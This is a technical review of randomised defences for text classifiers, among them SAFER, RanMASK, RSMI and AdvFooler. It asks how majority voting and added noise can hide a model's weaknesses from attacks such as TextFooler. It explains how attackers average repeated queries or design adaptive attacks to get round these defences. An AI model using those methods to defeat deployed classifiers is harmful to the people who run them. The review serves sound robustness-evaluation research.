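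Zeng and colleagues measured the entropy of the predictions on 1,000 AG's News texts at the start of TextFooler's attack. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads to other classes. The average was 0.006 for SAFER, while for RanMASK it was 0.025 at 5% masking, 0.102 at 50% and 0.587 at 90%. With natural logarithms, a vote of 99 to 1 has an entropy of about 0.06, and a vote of 73 to 27 has about 0.58. If the figures describe shares of 100 votes, SAFER's draws were unanimous on most texts.

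SAFER's figure is low even though it can replace almost every word, because the base classifier was trained on copies altered this way, and a sports report with different synonyms is still recognisably about sport. The vote depends on how much the margins vary compared with their average, and two copies can differ in many words yet have similar margins.

A majority vote still loses some information at 90% masking. If the defence makes 100 new draws for each query, the first edit in the σ = 2 column lowers the average margin about 96% of the time, but it lowers the number of correct votes only about 87% of the time. TextFooler would therefore reject useful edits more often under voting and compare synonyms less accurately.

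This may account for some of the ten-point gap at 90% masking, but voting could also have made the classifier more robust. Real margins need not follow a bell curve. A few draws in which the attacker's words are visible and produce extreme wrong scores can pull the average margin below zero while most draws still vote correctly. The benchmark figures do not separate the two effects.

### Further tests in the RanMASK paper

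Zeng and colleagues varied the masking rate from 5% to 90% on AG's News and took the mean of five training runs at each rate. With averaged scores, accuracy under attack generally rose with the masking rate and was highest at 90%. With majority voting, accuracy under attack fell steeply between 5% and 30%, then rose again.

The flattened scores can explain the dip. As the masking rate rises from 5%, the draws disagree more often, so the attack regains some of the information that the vote had hidden. At higher rates, masking the attacker's words gives more protection, and accuracy recovers. Zeng and colleagues warn that someone who tuned the defence by its voting results could choose the wrong masking rate. The certificates also favour a rate of 90% over 5%.

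The same pattern appears with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters within words. The figures show accuracy under attack on AG's News.

| Defence | BERT-Attack, averaged | BERT-Attack, vote | DeepWordBug, averaged | DeepWordBug, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 29.0% | 63.4% | 31.9% | 78.4% |
| RanMASK, 5% masking | 25.6% | 63.0% | 23.4% | 77.1% |
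| RanMASK, 90% masking | 38.3% | 46.3% | 39.6% | 51.8% |

These results are useful because the TextFooler figures in the two papers are not independent. Three of the 2023 paper's four authors also worked on the benchmark. Both papers give the same voting results, 78.6% for SAFER and 68.6% for 5% masking, but their other figures differ. Zeng and colleagues report 5.6% for undefended BERT, compared with 19.1% in the benchmark, and averaged results of 26.1% for SAFER and 13.2% for 5% masking. The voting and averaged results in at least one of the papers may therefore come from different test conditions.

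One known difference is that Zeng and colleagues let SAFER use the attacker's own synonyms. In the benchmark, sharing synonyms raised SAFER's averaged accuracy from 31.8% to 46.6%. If the 78.6% also came from a test with shared synonyms, it should be compared with 46.6%, and voting would still add 32 points. This mismatch could exaggerate the gap for SAFER but would not explain most of it.

Averaging sometimes gave higher accuracy than voting. On IMDB, with 30% masking and RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT) as the base classifier, accuracy under TextFooler was 23.5% with averaging and 18.0% with voting. Under BERT-Attack, it was 22.0% with averaging and 17.0% with voting. The reported sample size is 1,000 texts, but every accuracy figure for IMDB is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be with 200 texts. If only 200 were used, differences of 5 to 5.5 points could be due to chance.

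The choice of rule also affects the paper's main claim. With RoBERTa on AG's News, RanMASK at 90% masking had the highest accuracy under all three attacks when it used voting. With averaging, it led only under TextFooler, at 42.7% against 24.6% for the next best defence. A model trained on additional attacked texts beat it under BERT-Attack, by 39.1% to 30.0%, and under DeepWordBug, by 49.7% to 45.4%.

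### Voting in use and in tests

Both papers conclude that voting is likely to make a defence much stronger in practice, and both recommend averaged scores for proving that a new defence works. These conclusions are compatible because an attacker may be unable to find a text that fools the model even though one exists.

The practical case for voting is that near-unanimous votes force attackers to switch from score-based attacks to label-only ones, which are harder to carry out. A company running a spam filter may care more about how many attacks succeed than about how many could succeed. But Li and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of effective ways to attack voting-based ensembles in the literature". SAFER's 78.6% therefore shows how well it withstands an attack designed for ordinary scores. Zeng and colleagues add that its accuracy drops significantly if the attack changes more than one word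 at a time. The bell-curve model also predicts this drop, because with a spread of 0.4, the correct label would lose 11 votes if three edits were made together.

Voting also gives less protection if the defender's base classifier is publicly available, because the attacker could then follow the average score of the draws, as Tramèr and colleagues did with EMPIR.

Averaging makes a test more informative, but it also changes the defence. A text that is misclassified when scores are averaged may still be classified correctly by majority vote, so 31.8% is not an exact measure of the original SAFER's robustness. To measure that, a tester would have to count the votes on the texts found by attacking the averaged scores. The designers of RSMI, another defence that votes, also tested it with averaged scores.

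### Voting among different models

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) make a stronger case for voting in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, which tests image classifiers. They combined three networks trained separately on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, each with a different kind of adversarial training (PGD, TRADES or MART). Under attack, the ensemble was 51.9% accurate when it summed the networks' logits, which gives the same answer as averaging them. It was 57.4% accurate with a majority vote, even though the attacks on the vote were designed for voting.

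The reason was that the PGD-trained network was weaker than the other two but could still outweigh them. On the images altered to fool the summed logits, it was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the TRADES network and 66.8% for the MART network. Its confident mistakes often decided the sum when the other two were right, whereas in a majority vote they could outvote it.

Devvrit and colleagues tested the vote much more thoroughly than the text studies did. In their most effective attack, the attacker picks the network with the lowest probability for the true class among those that still answer correctly, then changes the image slightly to mislead it. The attacker repeats this until the majority is wrong. Under the strongest version, the vote kept 57.3% accuracy. The same underlying attack left 65.2% when it followed the summed logits, as in the attack on EMPIR, so relying on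 the sum alone would have overstated the vote's robustness by about eight points. A label-only attack on about 2,500 images left 62.6%, which is above 57.3% and so gave no sign that the vote was masking gradients.

Voting added a modest 2.4 points to the accuracy of the best of the three networks, which was 54.9% on its own. In another experiment, with networks that were about equally robust, the best result from summing was 57.9% and the best from voting was 59.2%, which suggests that voting helps most when one network is much weaker than the rest.

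Voting also helps more when the members make different mistakes. A vote among three TRADES networks, trained identically except for their random starting points, kept 54.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, less than one point more than a single TRADES network. The draws in SAFER and RanMASK all come from one network, so they are likely to share even more of their weaknesses. A real gain of 47 points from voting is therefore implausible for RanMASK at 5% masking, where the draws also contain almost the same text. At 90% masking, the draws contain different words and may produce different mistakes, so more of the smaller gain there could be real.

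## RSMI: a defence tested without its own voting rule

Li and colleagues recommended testing new randomised defences with averaged scores. Two years later, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) did this in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*. Their defence, RSMI (randomized smoothing with masked inference), normally settles doubtful cases by majority vote, but their main tests replaced the vote with averaged logits. An appendix reports results with the vote and shows how much the vote adds on three datasets and two base models.

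### How RSMI classifies a text

SAFER and RanMASK randomise only the words, whereas RSMI also adds noise inside the network. BERT and RoBERTa, in the sizes used for the main tests, process a text in twelve layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. RSMI adds a small random amount to every number in three or four of these layers. It draws new amounts for each run from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

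The noise turns the network F into a smoothed classifier G, whose score is the average over all possible noise:

G(u) = E_δ[F(u + δ)], with δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here u is the input and δ is the noise. Image researchers add the noise to the pixels, but a word like "superb" can't be changed by a small amount, so Moon and colleagues add the noise to the outputs of the layers.

RSMI also masks a few words, which it chooses by their gradients. This gradient-guided masking is unrelated to gradient masking. The full procedure is as follows.

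1. Classify the text once and calculate how the loss for the predicted class would change with a small shift in each word's vector. The length of this gradient measures how strongly the word affects the answer.
2. Rank the words by that length and hide the top M, which is two to four words depending on the dataset and model.
3. Run the network five times on the masked text, with new noise each time, and count the votes.
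4. Apply a statistical test to the vote. If the majority is clear enough, return its class.
5. Otherwise, make 50 new copies of the text, each with M hidden words picked at random from the N highest-ranked ones. Run the network once on each copy and return the class with the most votes.

RSMI hides words with the largest gradients, on the theory that an attacker's substitutes are likely to be among them. In the film review that TextFooler altered, it might hide "grand" and "finale", and the network would have to judge "the acting is ___ and the ___ is lovely". In the unaltered review, it might hide "superb" and "lovely" instead. The network therefore trains on texts with their top-ranked words hidden. On IMDb, RoBERTa's clean accuracy was 93.0% with the defence and 93.1% without it.

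The published description of the statistical test leaves some doubt about how it works. The test treats each of the five draws as a coin toss, and the algorithm accepts the first vote if the p-value is above 0.98. On the usual definition, the p-value is the chance of getting at least as many heads as were observed, which is 0.03 for five heads, 0.19 for four and 0.50 for three. No vote would then pass, and RSMI would always go on to the 50 copies. If the p-value is instead the chance of getting that many heads or fewer, the values are 1.00, 0.97 and 0.81, and only a 5–0 vote passes.

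The 5–0 rule fits the stated purpose of the two steps, which is to save computing time, and it fits the measured speed. On QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, RSMI took 3.5 times as long per text as an undefended model. That seems too fast for 55 runs and a gradient calculation on every text, although a graphics processor can run many copies at once.

### Results with averaged scores

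Moon and colleagues replaced the vote because it would hide the model's confidence from TextFooler and PWWS and could "give a false impression about the robustness of RSMI". The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each dataset, with RoBERTa as the base model.

| Defence | IMDb | AG's News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 23.9% | 19.8% |
| InfoBERT | 7.6% | 30.2% | 23.0% |
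| FreeLB | 17.3% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Extra training on attacked texts | 28.9% | 61.0% | – |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 49.3% | 33.8% |
| RSMI without hidden words | 47.0% | 66.4% | 34.1% |
| RSMI | 73.4% | 74.1% | 49.0% |

FreeLB, like FreeLB++, is adversarial training on shifted word vectors. InfoBERT is a training method that limits what information the model retains about its input. RSMI also had the highest accuracy under PWWS and BAE, with 76.2% and 83.0% on IMDb. Under TextFooler on IMDb, its accuracy was 87.4% with a larger version of RoBERTa but only 62.9% with T5-Large, a different language model.

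The 73.4% comes from the best of three training runs, which averaged 71.0% and had a low of 69.5%. Choosing the best run helped some competing methods much more. FreeLB's three runs, for example, ranged from 0.2% to 17.3%, with a mean of 9.2%.

These figures cannot be compared with those of the 2021 benchmark, because Li and colleagues limited the number of changed words and queries, while Moon and colleagues used the attacks' default settings without such limits. RSMI therefore faced stronger attacks, which makes its results more impressive.

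The comparison with SAFER is less certain because the paper does not explain how it combined SAFER's draws. In the speed test, SAFER was as fast as an undefended model, which suggests that it used one draw per query instead of the 100 that Li and colleagues used. RSMI without hidden words was equally fast. If the attack tests also used one draw for these two defences, their scores were noisier than RSMI's, and the noise may have made them harder to attack. RSMI's lead over both could then be larger than the table shows. But SAFER would also have lost any real benefit it gets from combining many copies.

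The BAE results have a different problem. On AG's News with BERT, BAE averaged 170 queries against SAFER and 573 against RSMI, although it failed on most texts in both cases (80.0% and 86.1% of the test set stayed correctly classified). A failed attack has to work through the whole text, so the slightly higher failure rate doesn't explain why the number of queries more than tripled. TextFooler's average rose only from 447 to 503. BAE may have run with different settings against RSMI, but the paper doesn't explain the increase.

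### How much the vote adds

Restoring the original majority vote in the final step raised accuracy under TextFooler in all six combinations of dataset and base model. The table lists each gain with the amount of noise and the number of hidden words that Moon and colleagues used.

| Dataset and model | Noise σ | Hidden words | Averaged | Vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, BERT | 0.3 | 3 | 56.4% | 77.2% | 20.8 |
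| IMDb, RoBERTa | 0.4 | 4 | 73.4% | 81.9% | 8.5 |
| AG's News, BERT | 0.2 | 2 | 63.2% | 85.4% | 22.2 |
| AG's News, RoBERTa | 0.4 | 4 | 74.1% | 86.1% | 12.0 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.2 | 2 | 41.2% | 63.6% | 22.4 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.2 | 2 | 49.0% | 68.0% | 19.0 |

Under PWWS, the gains were smaller, from 6.5 to 19.1 points. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points in either direction.

The gains are smallest in the two cases with the most noise. RanMASK showed the same pattern, with a much larger gap at 5% masking than at 90%. The two noisiest cases also had the highest averaged accuracy and so the least room to improve. That doesn't fully explain the smaller gains, because voting cut the attack success rate by a smaller percentage for RoBERTa than for BERT (38% against 59% on IMDb, and 60% against 75% on AG's News). With only six cases and two base models, the link with noise remains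 tentative.

Voting also hides most of the difference between the two base models. On AG's News, RoBERTa was 10.9 points more accurate than BERT with averaging but only 0.7 points more accurate with voting. On IMDb, its lead was 17.0 points with averaging and 4.7 with voting. Someone comparing the models by their voting results might reasonably choose BERT for AG's News, even though it is the weaker classifier.

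Moon and colleagues nevertheless recommend the vote as a practical defence. Most word-level attacks, including the three they tested, need the model's probabilities, and a company can withhold these without making its classifier less accurate. The vote uses the same number of draws as averaging, so it needs no extra computing time. As with SAFER and RanMASK, the argument holds only while attackers need the probabilities and cannot run the base model themselves.

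### Random masking and the number of draws

One experiment in the paper shows directly how randomness can mislead an attack. Moon and colleagues removed the noise layers and the two-step vote, and trained a model that only hides words at random. They varied M, the number of hidden words, and k, the number of randomly masked copies averaged to get each score. For comparison, they trained a model that hides the words with the largest gradients. Without noise, this model always gives the same output for the same text, so there is no k to vary. The table shows attack success rates.

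| Hidden words | Random, 1 draw | Random, 5 draws | Random, 10 draws | Random, 50 draws | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.65% | 97.95% | 99.68% | 100% | 96.55% |
| 2 | 76.57% | 90.84% | 93.11% | 96.27% | 83.12% |
| 3 | 70.05% | 86.34% | 90.08% | 92.76% | 90.81% |
| 4 | 65.34% | 78.86% | 79.74% | 82.64% | 81.34% |
| 5 | 68.35% | 86.31% | 90.70% | 96.26% | 80.72% |

In every row, the attack succeeded more often as the number of draws rose, with an increase of 13 to 28 points from one draw to 50. More draws bring the classifier closer to its average answer over all possible masks. This gave the attacker a steadier score to follow, much as expectation over transformation does for an image attack. The extra draws would have made errors rarer if the average answer had been correct on the attacked texts.

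Suppose, for example, that one synonym lowers the average score by 0.05 and another by 0.03, while the choice of hidden words moves the score of a single draw by a standard deviation of 0.05. With one draw for each synonym, an attacker would pick the better one about 61% of the time. If the attacker averaged 50 draws for each, that would rise to about 98%. A greedy attack makes dozens of these comparisons on one text, and its errors add up.

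Moon and colleagues conclude that the random-masking model's robustness is "largely from attack obfuscation", citing Athalye and colleagues. This is clearest when the model hides one random word. Every attack succeeded with 50 draws, so hiding the word gave no protection. The 13% of attacks that failed with one draw did so only because the score was noisy.

The effect may be larger than the table shows. With a single draw, an unlucky choice of hidden words can produce a wrong answer, which counts as a successful attack. This probably accounts for some of the successes in the one-draw column, which still has the lowest success rates.

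In every row, choosing which words to hide by gradient did better than random masking with 50 draws. The advantage was 15.5 points with five hidden words and 13.2 with two, but only 1.3 with four. Moon and colleagues say that the attack success rate tends to fall as the model hides more words. It fell from 96.55% to 80.72% overall, but rose by almost eight points between two hidden words and three. Four attacks in five succeeded against even the best version, so most of RSMI's robustness must come from the noise layers, or from combining them with the hidden words.

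### Which parts of the gain are real

Adding noise substantially lowers attack success. In a test of RSMI's settings with two hidden words and three noise layers, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the success rate from 35.3% to 24.2%, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Using five noise layers instead of three, with σ at 0.2, cut the success rate from 35.3% to 29.9%. More noise could lower attack success by making the classifier more robust or by making its scores less reliable, and these tests do not distinguish between the two.

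The outputs of the network's layers give evidence that RSMI has a real effect. Moon and colleagues ran original texts and their attacked versions through the network and measured the distance between their outputs at each layer. In the undefended models, the distance stayed fairly constant up to the eighth layer and then grew rapidly. With RSMI, it dropped at layers 1, 5 and 9, where the noise enters. RSMI thus brought the outputs for the two texts closer together, whatever scores the attacker received. But the measurement covers only texts that an attack had produced, and a better search might have found others whose outputs differ greatly from those of the originals.

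It is harder to believe that the two-step procedure adds real robustness. Accuracy under TextFooler was 64% with five draws and no second step, and 74.1% with both steps. The paper attributes the gain to combining noise with random masks, which it says makes it "harder for the attack algorithms to estimate the optimal perturbation direction". That is close to a definition of gradient masking, and it resembles the reason for dismissing the random-masking results. The gain could still be partly real, because hiding different words in each of 50 copies may remove some of the attacker's substitutes and lead the classifier to make different mistakes on different copies. A tester would have to attack both versions using equally reliable scores to find out.

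The paper also credits a mathematical guarantee. Its theorem states that the smoothed classifier keeps its answer if the word vectors move by a distance of no more than

(1 / 2σ₁) × (1 + σ₂²) × … × (1 + σ_L²) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

where σ₁ to σ_L are the noise levels of the L layers, p_a and p_b are the smoothed probabilities of the two likeliest classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This formula cannot be right as printed. With a single noise layer, the permitted distance grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero, although a network without noise has no such guarantee. The paper itself quotes the standard result for that case, in which the first factor is σ/2 instead of 1/(2σ). At σ = 0.4, the theorem's distance is more than six times the standard one.

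Moon and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures that an attacked text lies within the distance the theorem permits, so even a corrected theorem would prove little about robustness to synonym substitution. They describe their evidence for RSMI's robustness as empirical.

### Running the successful attacks again

Because RSMI is random, a text that fools it once may not fool it again. Moon and colleagues took attacked texts that had fooled RSMI and classified them in 1,000 more runs, each with new noise and masks. In a typical run, RSMI classified most of them correctly. Its predictions for 1,000 unattacked texts were very stable between runs, so the texts that changed class were mainly the attacked ones.

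This is partly because TextFooler stops at the first wrong answer and counts it as a success. It therefore tends to stop when the text is only just on the wrong side of the boundary, or when the noise happens to push the score across it. Suppose a review has an average score of 0.52 for the correct class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. About one query in three will score below 0.5 and count as a success. If the attacker sends the same review again, the classifier will label it correctly about two times in three.

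An attack therefore counts as a success in the main results if RSMI gave a wrong answer once during the search. In the IMDb test with RoBERTa, 196 of the 930 attacks succeeded. If RSMI got more than half of those 196 texts right on a new run, as it did in the replay test, its accuracy on a single resubmission would be above 83%, not 73.4%. RSMI would then be stronger against an attacker with only one chance than the main results suggest. Attackers who may resubmit a text can still use one that usually fails, because they need only one wrong answer.

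Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on an ordinary classifier's true robustness, but for a randomised classifier it can be too high or too low. Noisy scores can steer the search away from texts that would reliably fool the classifier, which makes the measured accuracy too high. Counting a single unlucky run as a successful attack makes it too low. The ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye and colleagues used removes most of the underestimate but leaves the overestimate.

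A small change to the attack would help with both. If the attacker kept replacing words until the score fell well below 0.5, for instance to 0.35, the text would fool the classifier in nearly every run. The replay test does not show how many of the 196 texts could have been pushed that far.

### Two different classifiers

As with SAFER, replacing the vote with averaged logits changed both the classifier and the scores the attacker received. The 73.4% on IMDb was therefore measured on a classifier that averages logits in its final step, while a company using RSMI as designed would run the voting version. The 81.9% was measured on the voting version, but under an attack whose scores gave it little guidance.

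In a cleaner test, the tester would attack the averaged version, submit each altered text that it misclassifies to the voting version many times, and count the attack as successful only if the vote is wrong in more than half of those runs.

For IMDb with RoBERTa, this would mean resubmitting the 196 texts to the voting version. If it got all of them wrong, the 8.5-point gain from voting would be entirely false robustness. If it got at least 85 right, its accuracy under the new attack would be about 81.9% or higher, and there would be no reason to doubt the 81.9% figure. These numbers ignore small differences in clean accuracy between the two versions.

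Surviving this test would not prove that the vote is robust. Devvrit and colleagues attacked summed logits and missed many images that would fool the vote, so the tester should also attack the vote directly.

The main tests may also have left some voting in place. Moon and colleagues changed only the second step, so the first five draws still decided the answer by vote whenever their majority passed the statistical test. They do not report what score the attack received in those cases. If it was the share of votes, every 5–0 result gave a score of 1, and the attacker learned nothing from an edit that left the vote at 5–0.

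This could affect many queries, especially early in an attack. If each draw is right with probability 0.99, all five are right 95% of the time. That falls to 77% at a probability of 0.95 and 33% at 0.80. TextFooler ranks the words at the start, when the text is nearly intact and unanimous votes are most common, so its ranking could be nearly arbitrary. It could also reject useful synonyms because the vote stayed at 5–0.

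If the program instead returned the average logits of the five draws, the score would still be usable, though about three times as noisy as an average of 50. The second step must also have run fairly often during the attacks, since changing it alone lowered accuracy by up to 22.4 points. The code that Moon and colleagues released should show which score the attacks received. Until someone checks it, the averaged results could include some false robustness.

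The paper reports no adaptive attack. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE predate RSMI, and none of them was designed for its hidden words or its two steps. An attacker who knew the design could read the averaged logits of every draw and ignore the first vote. Because RSMI hides at most four words in an IMDb review, an attacker could also spread the damage over many small substitutions, or insert words with large gradients to draw the masks away from the substitutes that matter. It is unclear whether either of these last two methods would work, because a network trained with noise may also be less sensitive to small substitutions.

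Moon and colleagues expect that publishing RSMI may lead others to design attacks against it, and note that stronger attacks have typically broken earlier defences. Independent evidence on RSMI is thin. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), which introduced another defence that adds noise to the hidden layers, names SAFER and four other methods as its comparisons, but not RSMI. The benchmark *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) compares seven defences for the DeBERTa model on SST2, none of which is RSMI. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), which proposes a defence for chatbots, lists RSMI as related work.

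## AdvFooler: random noise and attackers who repeat their queries

Moon and colleagues tried to keep their defence from confusing the attacks in their main tests, but Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues designed AdvFooler to confuse attackers. They first posted it in 2023 and published it a year later in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. They argue that companies rarely share their classifiers' weights, so most real attackers can only submit texts and read the answers, which a defence can make less informative.

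Byun, Go and Kim (2021) had already applied the idea to images in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. They pointed out that query-based attacks assume each output corresponds exactly to the submitted input. They reported that a little random noise broke this assumption and stopped most of the eight attacks they tried, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### How AdvFooler works

AdvFooler adds small random noise to the values passed between the layers of a trained classifier. It draws new noise for every query from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν. RSMI also adds noise inside the network, but it trains the network with the noise and combines many draws. AdvFooler needs no retraining and uses one draw per query, so the same text gets a slightly different score each time.

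The operator raises ν until accuracy on ordinary texts has fallen by an acceptable amount, which Hoang and colleagues set at one percentage point. In one of their examples from AG's News, "Airlines" ranks as the most important word without noise, but adding noise moves "Yesterday" to the top. An attack would then start with a word that has little effect on the classifier's answer.

Altering the words themselves is too disruptive for this purpose. When Hoang and colleagues applied RanMASK's masking to an ordinary BERT model with one random draw per query, its accuracy on AG's News was 0% under all three attacks they tried.

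### What the noise does to an importance score

A word's importance is how much the score falls when the attacker deletes or masks the word. Hoang and colleagues prove that small noise turns this importance into a normally distributed random variable centred on the true value.

Split the classifier into two parts, so that h(x) is the list of numbers at the layer that receives the noise and g turns this list into the score for the true class. Let x be the original text, x̃ the text without the word, and v₁ and v₂ the noise in the two queries. Let a be the gradient of g at h(x) and b its gradient at h(x̃). For small noise, a straight-line approximation gives

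score(x) ≈ g(h(x)) + a·v₁

score(x̃) ≈ g(h(x̃)) + b·v₂

The measured importance is the difference between these scores:

I_measured ≈ I + a·v₁ − b·v₂

The noise terms average zero, so the centre is the true importance I. Each entry of v₁ has variance ν, and multiplying it by the matching entry of a multiplies that variance by the entry squared. The sum over all entries is ν‖a‖², where ‖a‖ is the length of the gradient. The two queries have independent noise, so their variances add up:

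Var(I_measured) ≈ ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

The printed theorem gives the variance as ν(‖a‖ + ‖b‖), without the squares, and its proof contains the same error. Rescaling the scores shows that the squares are needed. If all of a classifier's scores were multiplied by ten, the standard deviation of the measured importance would also be multiplied by ten and its variance by 100, but the printed formula multiplies the variance by only ten. With two gradients of length 0.5 and ν = 0.005, the correct standard deviation is 0.05, while the printed formula gives 0.07. The theorem's main conclusion still holds, because more noise makes the importance scores less reliable under either formula.

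The derivation covers noise at one layer, but AdvFooler adds noise at several, so the variance has more terms. The derivation also leaves out curvature in g, which can shift the average score away from the undefended model's score when the noise is larger.

### Results against ordinary attacks

Hoang and colleagues used the same limits on changed words and queries as the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each dataset, and the time BERT needed to classify the IMDB test set.

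| Defence | AG's News, BERT | AG's News, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 41.0% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 75 s |
| FreeLB | 49.9% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.8% | 75 s |
| SAFER | 46.7% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 63.6% | 1,772 s |
| RanMASK | 54.6% | 54.2% | 35.8% | 54.1% | 1,752 s |
| TMD | 51.6% | 55.2% | 45.1% | 66.4% | 100 s |
| AdvFooler | 50.1% | 53.3% | 49.1% | 63.7% | 77 s |

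TMD, or Textual Manifold Defense, moves the internal representation of a text towards those of ordinary texts. AdvFooler comes within a few points of the best defence in each column, and it slows BERT by less than 3%. An appendix also compares AdvFooler with RSMI. With BERT on IMDB, RSMI kept 51.4% accuracy, 2.3 points more than AdvFooler, but took about 12 times as long.

AdvFooler can also be added to other defences. Combined with FreeLB, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG's News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB. The model's scores remain usable. Expected calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 3.9% to 2.3% on AG's News and rose from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB. A company that can't switch to reporting only labels, because its customers need probabilities, could therefore still use AdvFooler.

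AdvFooler lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The largest drop was for BERT on AG's News, from 95.14% to 93.67%. The paper lists this drop as 0.53 points, which would be correct for a baseline of 94.20%, and reports that AdvFooler stays within one point of the base model.

Robustness depends heavily on where the noise is added. With RoBERTa on IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler ranged from 28.7% to 64.7% across five positions in the network, although clean accuracy varied by less than two points. The main results mostly come from the position that did best under TextFooler for each model and dataset, so they may be slightly optimistic for someone who has to choose a position before seeing any attack.

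AdvFooler helps far more on IMDB than on AG's News, possibly because the attacker is allowed to change only 10% of the words in a film review but 30% in a news item. A wrong ranking hurts the attack more when the attacker can replace fewer words. Yoo and colleagues also found that ranking mattered more on long reviews.

### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the scores. Suppose two words have true importance 0.10 and 0.06, and each independent measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the attacker measures each word once, the difference between the measurements has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The attacker ranks the words wrongly when this difference falls below zero, which happens about 29% of the time.

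Averaging 25 measurements of each word reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.014, and the order is then wrong about 0.2% of the time. The last column of the table gives the number of queries needed to rank all the words of a 44-word news item.

| Measurements per word | Chance of wrong order | Queries to rank 44 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 44 |
| 5 | 10% | 220 |
| 10 | 4% | 440 |
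| 25 | 0.2% | 1,100 |

An attacker may need fewer repeats than this. TextFooler scores the original text only once, and the noise in that query raises or lowers every word's importance by the same amount, so it can't change the words' order. If the 0.05 includes this shared noise and the two gradients have the same length, a single measurement gives the wrong order only 21% of the time.

Attackers also don't need to repeat queries when deleting one word lowers the score much more than deleting another. In the film review from the first section, deleting "superb" lowered the score by 0.23 and deleting "acting" lowered it by 0.04. With independent measurements at the same noise level, one query for each word would put them in the wrong order only about 0.4% of the time. An attacker could therefore repeat queries only for words with similar effects, where choosing the wrong word also harms the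 attack less.

The AdvFooler paper says in its limitations section that it did not test an attacker who averages queries, and concedes that the average importance would be close to that of the undefended model. But an appendix reports such a test, with expectation over transformation added to TextBugger and TextFooler. The table compares the results for BERT with those of the ordinary attacks.

| Model and attack | AG's News, TextBugger | AG's News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler |
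|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no averaging | 35.2% | 36.8% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| AdvFooler, no averaging | 50.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% | 49.1% |
| AdvFooler, averaging, same query limit | 72.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| AdvFooler, averaging, 10 times the limit | 40.5% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 41.2% |

With the same query limit, averaging made the attack much weaker. The limit for a 44-word text is 2,200 queries. If the attacker repeats each query 25 times, ranking the words uses half of them. The other 1,100 yield only 44 averaged scores, fewer than the 50 synonyms that TextFooler may try for a single word. Averaging would also remove some lucky successes if the mean score, and not just one noisy run, had to give the wrong class. The appendix gives neither the number of repeats nor the rule for success.

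With ten times the limit, averaging removed about two-thirds of AdvFooler's gain under TextFooler on AG's News (9.1 of 13.3 points), but only about a fifth on IMDB (7.9 of 37.2). On IMDB, averaging lowered AdvFooler's accuracy from 49.1%, the main table's result for TextFooler, to 41.2%. The appendix instead gives the accuracy without averaging as 40.7%, which is the main table's result for BERT-Attack and makes averaging appear to have had no effect.

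Hoang and colleagues conclude from this test that averaging is neither very practical nor very effective against AdvFooler. At least on AG's News, their results support the point about practicality better than the point about effectiveness.

On IMDB, the query limit probably does not explain why AdvFooler kept so much of its gain. TextFooler needed 439 queries on average against undefended BERT, so repeating each one 25 times would take about 11,000, well under the raised limit of 100,000 for a 200-word review. If averaging had recovered the undefended model's scores, accuracy should have fallen much closer to 11.9%. Either the test used too few repeats and left noise in the scores, or the noisy classifier is harder to fool on average.

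A test with HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose words, gives some support to the second explanation. Under this attack, BERT without a defence kept 37.7% accuracy on AG's News and 59.3% on IMDB. AdvFooler kept 60.8% and 84.4% when the attacker used the noisy model, and 48.3% and 77.3% when the attacker used the original model without noise. Removing the noise from the attacker's calculations took away 12.5 of the 23.1 points gained on AG's News, but only 7.1 of the 25.1 points gained on IMDB.

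The remaining 10.6 and 18.0 points may still overstate AdvFooler's real robustness if HotFlip stopped as soon as the label flipped, as TextFooler did against RSMI, and left the texts only just misclassified.

### The same contest on images

The theory of these defences is more developed for images. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studied a defence that adds new random noise to the image at every query. A typical attacker estimates the slope of the score by making a small random change to the image and comparing the scores before and after. The change in score grows with the size of the attacker's step, while the error in the comparison grows with the defender's noise. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on r, the size of the noise divided by the size of the step.

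For attacks that estimate gradients, Qin and colleagues derive a limit on the number of queries that grows in proportion to

(r + √2/2)²

Noise as large as the attacker's step (r = 1) raises this limit to 5.8 times its noise-free value, and noise 20 times as large raises it to about 860 times. But because this is an upper limit on the number of queries an attacker needs, a real attack could still succeed with far fewer, so the theorem cannot guarantee any protection.

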